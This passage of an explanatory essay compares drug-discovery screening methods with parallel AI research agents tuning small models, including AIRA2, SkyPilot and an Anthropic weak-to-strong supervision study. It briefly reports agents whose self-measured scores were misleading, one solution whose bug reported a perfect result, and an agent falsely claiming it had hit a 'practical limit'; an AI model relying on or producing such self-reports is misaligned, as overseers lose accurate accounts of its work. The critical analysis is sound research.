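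3. Release the molecules that stuck, and repeat the first two steps with fresh protein.
4. Copy the remaining barcodes many times and read them with a DNA sequencer.

The hits are the compounds whose barcodes have become much more common than the rest. Lowe recalls presentations about libraries with more members than there were compounds in the Chemical Abstracts Service, the main registry of known chemicals. They brought back some of the excitement of the 1990s, and he jokingly suggested a slogan for the revival, "this time it'll work!" He also noticed that chemists were paying more attention to molecular weight than before.

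The test shows only whether a compound sticks to an isolated protein. Many apparent hits do nothing when chemists remake them without the DNA, and *vScreenML v2.0* gives three possible reasons. The screeners may have identified the wrong compound, the DNA may have helped the compound stick, or the compound may bind without changing what the protein does. Chemists are also limited to reactions that leave the DNA intact.

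A very large library also produces more false signals by chance. Suppose a sequencer reads 100 million barcodes from a billion compounds, none of which binds to the target. Each barcode would be read 0.1 times on average, but chance alone would give about 75 compounds five or more readings, which would look like a strong signal. With two million compounds and the same average, probably no compound would get that many.

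In 2007 GSK bought Praecis, one of the companies that developed the method, and has since taken at least two compounds from such libraries into human trials. One of them, GSK2982772, blocks RIPK1, an enzyme involved in inflammation. In the library, GSK's chemists had found a very potent hit that affected none of the other kinases they tested. But in small Phase II trials in rheumatoid arthritis and ulcerative colitis, patients on the drug did no better than those on placebo. A test on isolated RIPK1 could not have shown whether blocking it would help these patients. The hit and its relatives were also much weaker against the mouse version of the enzyme, which made this harder to test in animals.

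### Docking molecules that nobody has made

In docking, a program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein, tries a virtual molecule in many positions inside one of the protein's pockets, and scores how well it fits. Chemists then order only some of the best-scoring molecules. Suppliers can offer billions of molecules because their catalogues list combinations of building blocks that they can join with reliable reactions. This is a form of combinatorial chemistry in which the supplier makes a compound only after a customer orders it.

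One catalogue from the supplier Enamine grew from 1.56 billion molecules in March 2021 to 3.93 billion in August 2023, according to *Machine Learning-Boosted Docking Enables the Efficient Structure-Based Virtual Screening*. Close to 100 billion molecules are now for sale, and chemists could order more than four trillion, including those that no catalogue lists individually, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*.

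In 2019 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues docked 99 million molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics, and 138 million against D4, a dopamine receptor in the brain. They then tested 44 of the molecules in the laboratory on AmpC and 549 on D4. For D4 they included molecules with poor scores to check whether the scores predicted binding, and found that the hit rate fell fairly steadily as the scores got worse. They found 81 new types of molecule that bind to D4. Thirty of these were active below 1 micromolar, and one activated the receptor at 180 picomolar, a concentration more than 5,000 times lower.

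Lyu's team estimated from these results that the library contained 453,000 molecules that bind to D4, or about one in 300. At that rate, a random batch of 10,000 molecules would include about 33 binders, so an ordinary screen could also find some. With docking, the team found extremely potent binders after making only a few hundred molecules.

Later studies compared larger libraries with smaller ones. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* describes docking 7 million and then 2.6 billion molecules against the same receptor. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its hits bound more tightly. Some of these hits changed the receptor's activity at nanomolar concentrations, while none from the smaller library had a measurable effect. However, the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. If the true hit rate is 10%, a batch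 of 34 contains three or four hits on average but could easily contain one or six.

In 2025 Fangyu Liu and colleagues screened AmpC again, this time with 1.7 billion molecules, and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate was about twice that of the 2019 screen, and the hits were more potent. The team found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because it tested 35 times as many molecules. When it drew random samples from its results, hit rates varied widely until a sample included several hundred molecules, so the 44 molecules tested in 2019 are a weak basis for comparison.

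The bell-curve model would predict a modest improvement, because a library 17 times as large raises the expected top score only from about 5.7 standard deviations to 6.2.

Larger libraries also put more scoring errors at the top of the list. If one molecule in ten million gets an excellent score because of a flaw in the program, a library of 99 million contains about ten of them and a library of 1.7 billion about 170. Chemists who order only the top few hundred molecules could spend much of their money on these errors. In 2023 Lyu, John Irwin and Brian Shoichet reported that such errors become more common as libraries grow, although better-fitting molecules do too.

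A second scoring method that makes different mistakes can remove many of the errors. In a 2024 test on AmpC, Shoichet's group made 128 high-scoring molecules, including 39 that other methods had flagged as probable errors. None of the 39 had a detectable effect on AmpC, while 57% of the other 89 blocked it. Without the second check, the hit rate would have been about 40%.

The largest catalogues are too big to dock in full. At one second per molecule, four trillion would take a single processor about 127,000 years. Researchers use shortcuts instead. Some train a machine-learning model on a sample of docked molecules and use it to predict which others will score well, while others dock the building blocks first or search among molecules similar to those that have already scored well. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration* notes that chemists usually look only at the top 0.01% of molecules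 or fewer, so an ideal shortcut could reduce the computing by a factor of 10,000 or more. But these shortcuts are designed to find the molecules with the best docking scores, so they have the same errors as docking.

Larger libraries have so far given both better hits and more errors. These studies measured how molecules act on one protein, so they can't show whether the hits will make better medicines.

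### Recursion's pictures of cells

Recursion, founded in Salt Lake City in 2013, tests compounds on whole cells. Its biologists imitate a disease in human cells, often by disabling a gene. Robots add compounds, and microscopes photograph the stained cells. Software then measures more than a thousand features of the cells' appearance to find compounds that make diseased cells look healthy again.

Recursion can run up to millions of experiments a week, according to its *Positive Phase 1b/2 Results from Ongoing REC-4881 TUPELO Trial* (2025). Armstrong's forecast of 100,000 compounds a day in 1999 already implied 700,000 a week. The larger change is that each well now yields many measurements, where an older assay would have given a single number. But even a thousand measurements of the same cells can all mislead if the cells don't behave like the diseased tissue in a patient.

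Recursion raised $436 million when it went public in 2021. In 2024 it merged with Exscientia, another AI drug company, and promised ten trial results in the near term. In May 2025 it dropped or paused three of its most advanced drugs (BioPharma Dive, 2025).

One of these was REC-994, for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. After 12 months the drug appeared safe, but neither patients nor doctors reported an improvement, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*. Recursion (2025) emphasised promising signs in brain scans and a disability score at the higher dose, but the lower dose showed unfavourable trends. The promising signs disappeared when the trial continued, and patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose showed no similar trend. Alliance to Cure's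 *Recursion's REC-994* (2025) gives the company's explanation to patients.

Such signs often appear by chance when a trial measures many things. If a drug does nothing and each of ten independent measures has a 10% chance of looking encouraging, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

REC-2282, for the tumour disease neurofibromatosis type 2, had a similar problem. Its trial passed a check meant to stop drugs unlikely to work, but mainly because of patients on the lower dose, according to Recursion's results for early 2025. The higher dose failed the check, and few tumours shrank much. Recursion paused the third drug, for *C. difficile* infections, because better treatments had reduced the need for it. In June 2025 the company announced it would cut about 20% of its staff, according to Global Genes' *Recursion Cuts Staff to Extend Cash Runway* (2025).

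| Drug | Disease | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Dropped in May 2025 |
| REC-2282 | Neurofibromatosis type 2 | Dropped in May 2025 |
| REC-3964 | *C. difficile* infection | Paused in May 2025 and offered to other companies |
| REC-4881 | Familial adenomatous polyposis | Phase III due to start in the second half of 2027 |
| REC-1245 | Solid tumours | Phase I |
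| REC-7735 | Tumours with a particular mutation | First trial due to start in the second half of 2026 |

Recursion's best result so far is for REC-4881, a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP). In this inherited disease, a faulty copy of the gene APC causes hundreds or thousands of polyps to grow in the gut, and without treatment they almost always lead to cancer. Recursion disabled APC in human cells, screened thousands of compounds, and found that drugs blocking two enzymes called MEK1 and MEK2 made the cells look healthy. It then licensed one of these drugs, now called REC-4881, from Takeda, which had already tested it in cancer patients. The screen, which was small by the standards of the 1990s, found a new use for an existing molecule.

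In December 2025 Recursion reported results for 12 patients. After 12 weeks of treatment, the total size of their polyps had fallen by a median of 43%, and nine of the 12 had improved. Twelve weeks after they stopped taking the drug, nine of the 11 patients still in the analysis had smaller polyps than at the start.

The trial had no placebo group, so Recursion compared its patients with 55 similar untreated patients in a Dutch registry. The untreated patients' polyps grew by a median of 28% a year, or about 6% in 12 weeks. Measurement error could make such slow growth look like slight shrinkage in some patients, but it could hardly produce the trial's median fall of 43%. But the doctors knew that every patient was taking the drug, which could have influenced their measurements. Three of the 19 patients in the safety analysis had severe side effects, which is a concern in treating a lifelong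 disease.

In November 2026 Recursion and the FDA agreed on the design of a Phase III trial, according to *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026). The company lost $131 million in the second quarter of 2026, but a further $200 million raised from investors should keep it going into 2029, according to *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (The Biotech Times, 2026).

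Some of Recursion's newer work looks more like Black's method than like a large screen. REC-7735 blocks a mutant form of PI3Kα, an enzyme that drives some cancers, and is more than 100 times as selective for the mutant as for the normal form. Recursion (2026) says going from the first new hit to this compound took ten months and 242 compounds, or about 24 a month. For maraviroc, Pfizer's chemists made 965 compounds in two and a half years, or about 32 a month, so Recursion saved time by needing fewer compounds. But Recursion was working on an enzyme that other cancer drugs already blocked, while Pfizer had to discover how a small molecule could stop HIV from using its receptor.

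The imaging also supplies new targets. The two companies found one for a brain disease by disabling genes across the whole genome in human nerve cells, and Genentech selected it in August 2026. Chemists still have to find a molecule that acts on it.

### Rentosertib, designed by AI

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Its software ranked possible targets using biological data and published research, and the company chose TNIK, an enzyme that no drug for the disease had targeted. Another program proposed molecules to block the enzyme, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80 before selecting rentosertib.

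In a Phase IIa trial published in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose, taken once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo.

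This is encouraging, because the disease normally makes lung capacity fall. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients. Based on the published margins of error, the difference was about 119 millilitres, plus or minus roughly 130, so chance could explain it. Some patients also stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A larger and longer trial is needed to establish whether the drug works.

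Rentosertib reached patients without a massive screen, so even a clear success would be little evidence that testing more compounds helps. It would be better evidence that software can choose a good target and reduce the number of molecules chemists have to make.

Other AI drugs have done worse. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. AI drugs have done better than other drugs in Phase I, but Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage may not last in later trials.

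### Scannell on AI in drug discovery

Scannell thinks that some of the first AI-driven drug companies repeated an old mistake. He told Lubroth that they chose assays that made data easy to collect instead of ones that reproduced the important features of a human disease. He thinks training AI on data from poor disease models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second", and he suspects that this choice of assays explains many of the past decade's disappointments.

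He was speaking as an outsider and didn't accuse Recursion by name. Recursion's record fits his criticism only partly. The cell models for REC-994, REC-2282 and REC-4881 all started from a genetic fault known to cause the disease, which should have made them more realistic than most. Yet the first two drugs failed to help patients. Starting from the right cause evidently isn't enough if cells in a dish lack other features of the disease, or if making them look healthy doesn't repair the damage in a patient.

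In an earlier essay for the OECD, Scannell predicted that AI would help chemists but have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. Software that learns from examples needs data that closely resemble the problem it must solve. Such data are scarce for diseases that still lack good laboratory models, and better data are slow and expensive to produce.

Scannell doesn't object to testing more compounds when the test is good. He is enthusiastic about companies that first build a realistic assay and then use AI to scale it up or get more information from it. He names several that he thinks do this well, some of which he advises.

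Scannell also gives a reason not to judge AI too early, an analogy he credits to David Shaywitz. The first American factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, so productivity hardly improved. The large gains came over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many AI drug companies are still at the first stage. Nobody yet knows what a similar redesign of drug research would look like, so we can't use the analogy to predict how large the gains will be.

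### Medicines so far

None of the three approaches has visibly raised the output of medicines. The evidence is least favourable to DNA-encoded libraries, because they have had the most time. GSK published results from a library of 800 million compounds in 2009, so at the industry's usual pace the first approved drugs should be arriving about now. No approved drug appears to have come from one of these libraries. Companies didn't adopt the method widely until later, so a few approvals in the next several years would still fit a useful but modest contribution.

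Very large docking screens are too recent to judge. A drug that began with one in 2019 would typically reach the market around 2033. The hit rates are a good reason to expect cheaper starting points, but those alone would raise output per dollar only slightly.

Recursion's first group of drugs has mostly failed, and most of its newer ones are in Phase I or about to enter it. REC-4881 should be the first clear test of Recursion's approach. If its Phase III trial starts on time and takes two and a half years, and review and launch take another year and a half, the drug could reach patients in about 2031.

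## AI agents running many small training experiments at once

Drug researchers may have to wait until the 2030s to learn whether their newest screens lead to medicines, but a machine learning experiment on a small model can finish in five minutes. An AI research agent, a system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help, can start the next one immediately. Researchers can therefore measure within days what they gain by running more experiments at once.

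### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It lets an agent spend the night improving the training of a small language model. One file prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another is the training script, in which the agent may change anything, including the model's size and design. The third contains instructions in plain English, written by a person. The agent repeats four steps:

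1. Change the training script.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models.
3. Measure the validation loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of its training.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise undo it.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. The loss is measured in bits per byte, and a byte is roughly one letter of English. A loss of 1 means that, given the preceding text and the model's predictions, identifying the next letter takes about one yes-or-no answer on average.

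Giving each model five minutes of training lets the agent compare large and small models fairly. It also makes the results depend on the GPU, because a faster GPU fits more training into the same time.

According to VentureBeat, Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run of about 700 experiments, 20 of which led to improvements. Together, the 20 changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, though such gains may not hold at much larger scale.

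Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for better models. Those methods mostly choose changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet.

The loop is a design-make-test cycle like the one James Black's chemists used to find cimetidine, but each round takes minutes instead of weeks. It is just as sequential, because a single agent follows one path. Karpathy wanted the next version to use many agents in parallel and "emulate a research community".

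### One agent with 16 GPUs

The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on rented computers, tried a simpler kind of parallel search by giving a single agent, Claude Code, 16 GPUs for eight hours. They instructed it to submit each experiment and move on to the next idea without waiting for the result. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 gave valid results. The loss fell from 1.003 to 0.974. The run cost less than $300, or about 40 cents per valid result.

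With one GPU, an agent usually changes one thing, waits, and then decides what to change next. With 16 GPUs, the agent ran batches of 10 to 13 experiments and could test combinations. For example, it could try three values of one setting with four values of another by running 12 experiments in one five-minute round. Varying the settings separately would take only six experiments, but could miss two values that work well only together. Bayer's chemists made every combination of pieces for the same reason when they were looking for sorafenib.

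In one batch the agent tried six model widths. The results improved as the model got wider, so the agent doubled the original width. An even wider model did worse, because it was too slow to learn enough in five minutes. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one GPU might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no improvement and given up. That is plausible, but nobody ran the one-GPU search to check.

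Thirteen of the GPUs were Nvidia H100s and three were H200s, a faster chip. Nobody told the agent about the difference, but it noticed that identical scripts scored about 0.005 lower on some machines, and worked out that the H200s were fitting about 9% more training steps into the five minutes. From then on it screened ten or more ideas at a time on the H100s and reran the best two or three on the H200s. The second test sometimes reversed the first. For example, one setting for the end of training sometimes did better on the H100s but consistently did worse on the H200s.

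The gains shrank quickly as the run went on.

| What the agent was changing | Experiments | Loss at the end | Fall in loss | Experiments per 0.001 of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training settings | about 200 | 0.981 | 0.022 | 9 |
| Model width | about 220 | 0.977 | 0.004 | 55 |
| Settings for the wider model | about 140 | 0.975 | 0.002 | 70 |
| The rule that updates the model | about 140 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 140 |
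| Combinations of the remaining settings | about 210 | 0.974 | under 0.0001 | over 2,000 |

Part of this progress may have come from the chips. The 0.975 in the third row is an H200 result. If the earlier figures came from H100s, switching chips alone would lower the loss by about 0.005, which is more than all the improvement after the second row and about a sixth of the total.

### The ninefold speed-up

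SkyPilot reports that the agent reached its best loss in eight hours instead of the 72 it would have needed with one GPU, which is nine times faster. The one-GPU search was a simulation. At ten experiments an hour, 72 hours is enough for about 720 experiments, close to the number of valid results in the real run. SkyPilot therefore seems to have assumed that an agent with one GPU would need just as many experiments. If so, the ninefold speed-up is the ratio of the two throughputs, 90 experiments an hour to ten. The parallel search used 128 GPU-hours, about 1.8 times as many as the simulated one.

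A real one-GPU agent might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from each result before choosing the next. Karpathy's overnight run lowered the loss by 0.028 in 126 experiments, almost as much as SkyPilot's 0.029 in about 700. At 12 an hour, 126 experiments take ten and a half hours, so by this comparison 16 GPUs saved only two or three hours. The comparison is very rough, since these were single runs with different starting scores, but it suggests that progress need not grow in proportion to the number of experiments.

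More agents or GPUs can have three different effects:

- **Faster arrival:** the search reaches the same result in less time.
- **A better final result:** the search ends at a result that one agent would not have reached with the same resources.
- **Duplicated work:** some of the extra experiments repeat what another agent has already learned, and add nothing.

To separate these effects, a study has to hold something equal, such as the number of experiments, the money spent or the hours of computing. SkyPilot's comparison measures only how much sooner results arrive, and that measurement depends on the simulation's assumption.

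### Equal numbers of experiments

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared Karpathy's single agent with a team of nine on the same five-minute training task, using the same language model for both. Three of the nine agents study past results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. The agents criticise one another's proposals before using any GPU time on them, keep a shared list of dead ends, and regroup around new ideas when progress stalls.

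Starting from a loss of 0.998, the team reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The comparison counts experiments, not hours, so the team did better because it chose better experiments, not because it had extra GPUs.

Both systems then started from a model that the team had already tuned for 50 experiments. The team accepted seven improvements in its next 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, though one of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting model. The single agent accepted none in 100, although it had the same list of dead ends. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the team's first improvement, a change in the order of two operations inside the model. This is evidence that the team reached a better final result, not just a quicker one.

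Counts of improvements can mislead because two runs of the same script give slightly different losses. An agent that made 100 changes with no real effect would still accept about four of them under Karpathy's rule. To guard against this, Gao's team had its agents repeat an experiment from a new random starting point when the gain was no more than twice the usual variation between runs. The agents then kept the change only if both runs beat the current best.

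The team's agents also read and wrote more text than the single agent, so the team cost more for the same number of experiments. The extra discussion may still be worth the money. In SkyPilot's run, the GPUs cost almost 30 times as much as the agent, so halving the number of experiments would save enough to pay for much more discussion.

The agents' reasoning takes time as well as money. Gao and colleagues found that their team of agents completed experiments 1.52 times as fast with two GPUs as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. Roughly these speedups would be expected if about 30% of the time on one GPU went on reasoning that extra GPUs can't shorten. In that case, even unlimited GPUs would make the team only about 3.3 times as fast. SkyPilot's agent got a ninefold increase in throughput from 16 GPUs, probably because it queued experiments without waiting for results.

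### Equal spending

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead compared arrangements of agents with equal total spending. One agent had a budget of $20 or $40, depending on the task, and four independent agents divided the same budget among them. The paper also tested a team of four agents that could see one another's solutions. Three times during each run, the team discarded its entire history except the best solution so far, and all four agents started again from there. These results are averages of three runs of each arrangement on each task.

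| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid puzzle (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Program for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language-model training (loss, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four independent agents did better than one on three of the tasks, but no better on language-model training, which is Karpathy's task. They may still have been faster there, because each had a quarter of the money and, working in parallel, they could presumably spend the full budget in about a quarter of the time. The study measures the final result for a given budget and doesn't compare how long the agents took.

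Luck probably explains much of this pattern. The best of four draws from a bell curve averages about one standard deviation better than a single draw. In the programming contest, single-agent results had a standard deviation of 210,000 points, so keeping the best of four attempts helps a lot. In language-model training, the standard deviation was only 0.003, which leaves little to gain. These figures are rough because they come from only three runs per task, but they suggest that independent agents help most where a single agent's results vary widely.

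All the agents slowed down as their histories grew. In the programming contest, they began by changing about 100 lines at a time, but the single agent was changing only a few by the time it had spent four dollars. On the processor task, 532 of the single agents' 763 turns produced no new program, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent just said it could improve no further. One agent said it had reached the "practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

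Tan and colleagues tested the remedy on stalled agents in the programming contest, either letting them continue or making them forget their earlier work and restart from the best solution. Four independent agents improved by 1.9% if they continued and by 7.0% if they restarted, which cost about half as much. For communicating teams, the gains were 1.4% and 9.2%.

In the main comparison, the team differed from the independent agents in both communicating and forgetting, so we can't tell from the final scores how much each contributed. On the language-model task, the team had already reached 0.975, better than the 0.980 of the other two arrangements, before it first forgot anything. Most of its further progress to 0.961 came in the round just after that first reset.

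This advice seems to contradict Gao's design, in which agents carefully record every failure, but both systems avoid a single long conversation in which an agent gets stuck on its own past attempts. Each of Gao's agents works in a short session, where it reads the shared notes it needs, does one job and stops. Tan's team also throws away the notes, and neither study shows whether Tan's team would have done better by keeping them. Drug discovery gives reasons to remember failures, since both Black's team and Pfizer's maraviroc chemists made progress by returning to a compound they had set aside.

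### Independent agents and shared results

The clearest evidence of duplicated work comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. Their agents attempted 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model. The score is roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agents would have beaten.

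In the full system, eight agents share a pool of solutions. Whenever an agent is free, it modifies one of the better solutions or combines two. For comparison, the researchers ran one agent with its own pool, and eight agents that began every attempt from nothing.

| Arrangement | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight agents starting from nothing each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
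| Eight agents with a shared pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The eight agents without a pool scored nearly as high after three hours as the single agent did after 24. They almost stopped improving after 24 hours, and by 72 hours they were only 1.7 points ahead of the single agent, well within the margin of error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that this arrangement in effect "wastes" seven of its eight GPUs.

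A conventional drug screen similarly makes many attempts and keeps only the best. The agents without a pool could not build even on their own earlier attempts, so the comparison measures the value of building on anyone's earlier results, rather than the value of communication alone.

With a shared pool, the extra agents also improved the final result. Eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9, while one agent using the same amount of computing over 24 hours scored 56.8. The researchers report that the gap had grown to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

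The agents also needed a reliable score. In the full system, a separate program tests every solution on the same hidden data. When the researchers let the agents measure their own success instead, eight agents scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same score one agent had reached with the reliable test, so the weaker test cancelled the benefit of eight times as much computing. In a similar set-up, one agent's solution had a bug that reported a perfect result whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would have kept that solution as its best indefinitely.

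On the task Gao and colleagues studied, the benefit of sharing results depended on how the agents were grouped. Their full team, whose agents shared results and could regroup around what they had learned, reached a loss of 0.9777. With the same number of experiments, a team whose agents couldn't see each other's results reached 0.9833. A team that shared everything but had its groups chosen in advance did no better, also ending at 0.9833. When the agents formed their own groups at the start and then kept them, they reached 0.9806.

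Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AREAL-RSI* when they asked four agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a GPU. They compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared their findings, and agents that shared findings and had specialised roles. Each role had its own kinds of idea to pursue, background knowledge and working methods. They tested two OpenAI models on four kernels each, and in seven of the eight cases every arrangement produced a working program.

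| Model and kernel | Independent (milliseconds) | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel 1 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel 2 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel 3 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel 4 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel 1 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel 2 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
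| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel 4 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone produced faster kernels than independent agents did in five cases and slower ones in two, both with the weaker model, Luna. Sharing with roles produced the fastest kernels in all seven cases, with running times 2% to 28% shorter than those of the independent agents.

Sharing can do harm because agents that read one another's solutions start to propose similar ones. In March 2026 the company Hyperspace AI ran Karpathy's loop on a network of 35 agents. When one of them found a better way to set a model's initial weights, 23 others adopted it within hours, according to VentureBeat. Sharing spreads a good idea quickly, but it can also leave most of the network exploring similar ideas. Zhou's system is designed to limit this problem. Its leading agent can send a working solution to any agent that might need it, but may pass an unsolved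 difficulty to only one other agent, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same uncertain diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement only once per case and did not give the three arrangements equal amounts of computing. If the arrangements were equally good, sharing with roles would have about a one in 2,200 chance of winning all seven cases, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but extra computing is still a possible one. They measured the quality of the final kernel but not how similar the agents' experiments were, so the study can't show that roles helped by reducing duplication.

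Copies of one language model, given the same task and the same results, are likely to come up with many of the same ideas. Makers of chemical libraries had the same problem in the 1990s, when rival suppliers often sold nearly the same compounds.

### A formula for agents and time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results with one, two, four and eight agents. It predicts the score P of N agents after t hours:

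P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The logarithms are base 10, so each rises by the same amount whenever its input is multiplied by ten. Each further agent or hour therefore adds less than the one before. The formula multiplies the two logarithms because a larger group of agents needs time to make use of its size. The outer step, g / (g + 1), keeps the score below 100.

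For one agent after 24 hours, the logarithms are 1.807 for time and 0.767 for agents. Multiplying the two together and then by 0.973 gives a g of 1.35 and a P of 57.4, compared with a real score of 56.8. With eight agents, the logarithm for agents rises to 1.600, g to 2.81 and P to 73.8, compared with a real score of 71.8. Using eight times as many agents therefore only about doubles g.

| Agents, after 24 hours | Score from the formula | Gain from doubling | Real score |
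|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | | 56.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 7.0 | not given |
| 4 | 69.7 | 5.3 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 4.1 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 76.9 | 3.1 | not tested |

The formula can also estimate how long one agent would take to match the score of eight. It would need about 36 hours to match what eight agents achieve in three, so the eight are 12 times as fast. To match their score after 24 hours, it would need about 93 days. That is far beyond the 72 hours the data cover, so the exact figure means little. But hardly anyone would run one agent for three months to catch up, so greater speed can lead to a better final result.

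For a fixed amount of computing, the formula gives its highest values for a moderate number of agents working for a moderate time. With 24 GPU-hours, the value is 57.4 for one agent working 24 hours, 61.0 for four working six hours, 59.6 for eight working three hours and 53.0 for 24 working one hour. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so a budget 100 times as large is best split among ten times as many agents, each working ten times as long.

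These predictions depend on the shape of the curve, which the researchers chose in advance. They required the fitted score to approach 100 as agents or hours increase, so the formula can't show a lower ceiling even if one exists. The measured scores hint at a lower ceiling, because going from four agents to eight added only 0.6 points after 24 hours, and after 72 hours four agents scored slightly higher than eight, at 76.5 to 76.0. But the margins of error are about 3.5 points, so the predicted four-point gain at 24 hours could still be right.

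The researchers then replaced the agents' language model, Gemini 3.0, with the newer Gemini 3.1. They kept the number that multiplies N, 4.854, and refitted the other two using runs with one and two agents. The new formula predicted the results of eight agents with a typical error of 3.6 points, which suggests that the benefit of extra agents depends more on how the system organises them than on the model. The agents did improve much faster with the newer model. Eight of them scored 71.7 after three hours, a level that took eight agents 24 hours with the older model.

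## Whether small training experiments predict what matters

Extra agents can improve a score, but the scores in these studies came from small models and past competitions. Karpathy's loop ranks changes by a five-minute training run, while an AI company wants to know which changes will improve a model that trains for months on thousands of GPUs. A five-minute run on one GPU takes roughly 10^17 arithmetic operations, and training a leading model takes perhaps 10^25 to 10^26, at least a hundred million times as many. As with a drug assay, the value of testing more ideas depends on ρ, here the correlation between an idea's effect in the small run and its effect in the large one.

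### Changes that reversed their effect

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours improving an image-recognition model. It ran about 100 experiments, changing one thing in each. It began with models of up to about six million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It then moved to 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three techniques that had lowered accuracy in the small model raised it in the larger one.

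| Technique | Effect on accuracy, small model | Effect on accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (making the correct answers slightly less certain) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the model during training) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

All three techniques help stop a model from memorising its training images. A small model on an easy task hardly needs them. A model with nearly four times as many parameters memorises more easily, and CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class. The small test therefore erred in the same direction each time, and repeating it would only have made the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

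This was a single run by one agent. The data, the model's size and parts of the training procedure changed together, so size may not be the main cause. A difference of 0.13 points could also be noise. The agent kept its old settings until a person told it to retune them for the larger model.

Most of the agent's progress on CIFAR-10 came from one early change, a standard component that raised accuracy by 21 points. An effect that large is unlikely to reverse in a bigger model, but an effect of half a point can, and nearly all the improvements late in a search are small. In SkyPilot's run, using a chip that was only 9% faster reversed the ranking of some settings.

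### From small models to a commercial one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried to apply an agent's discovery to a commercial model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had nine agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that a method closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

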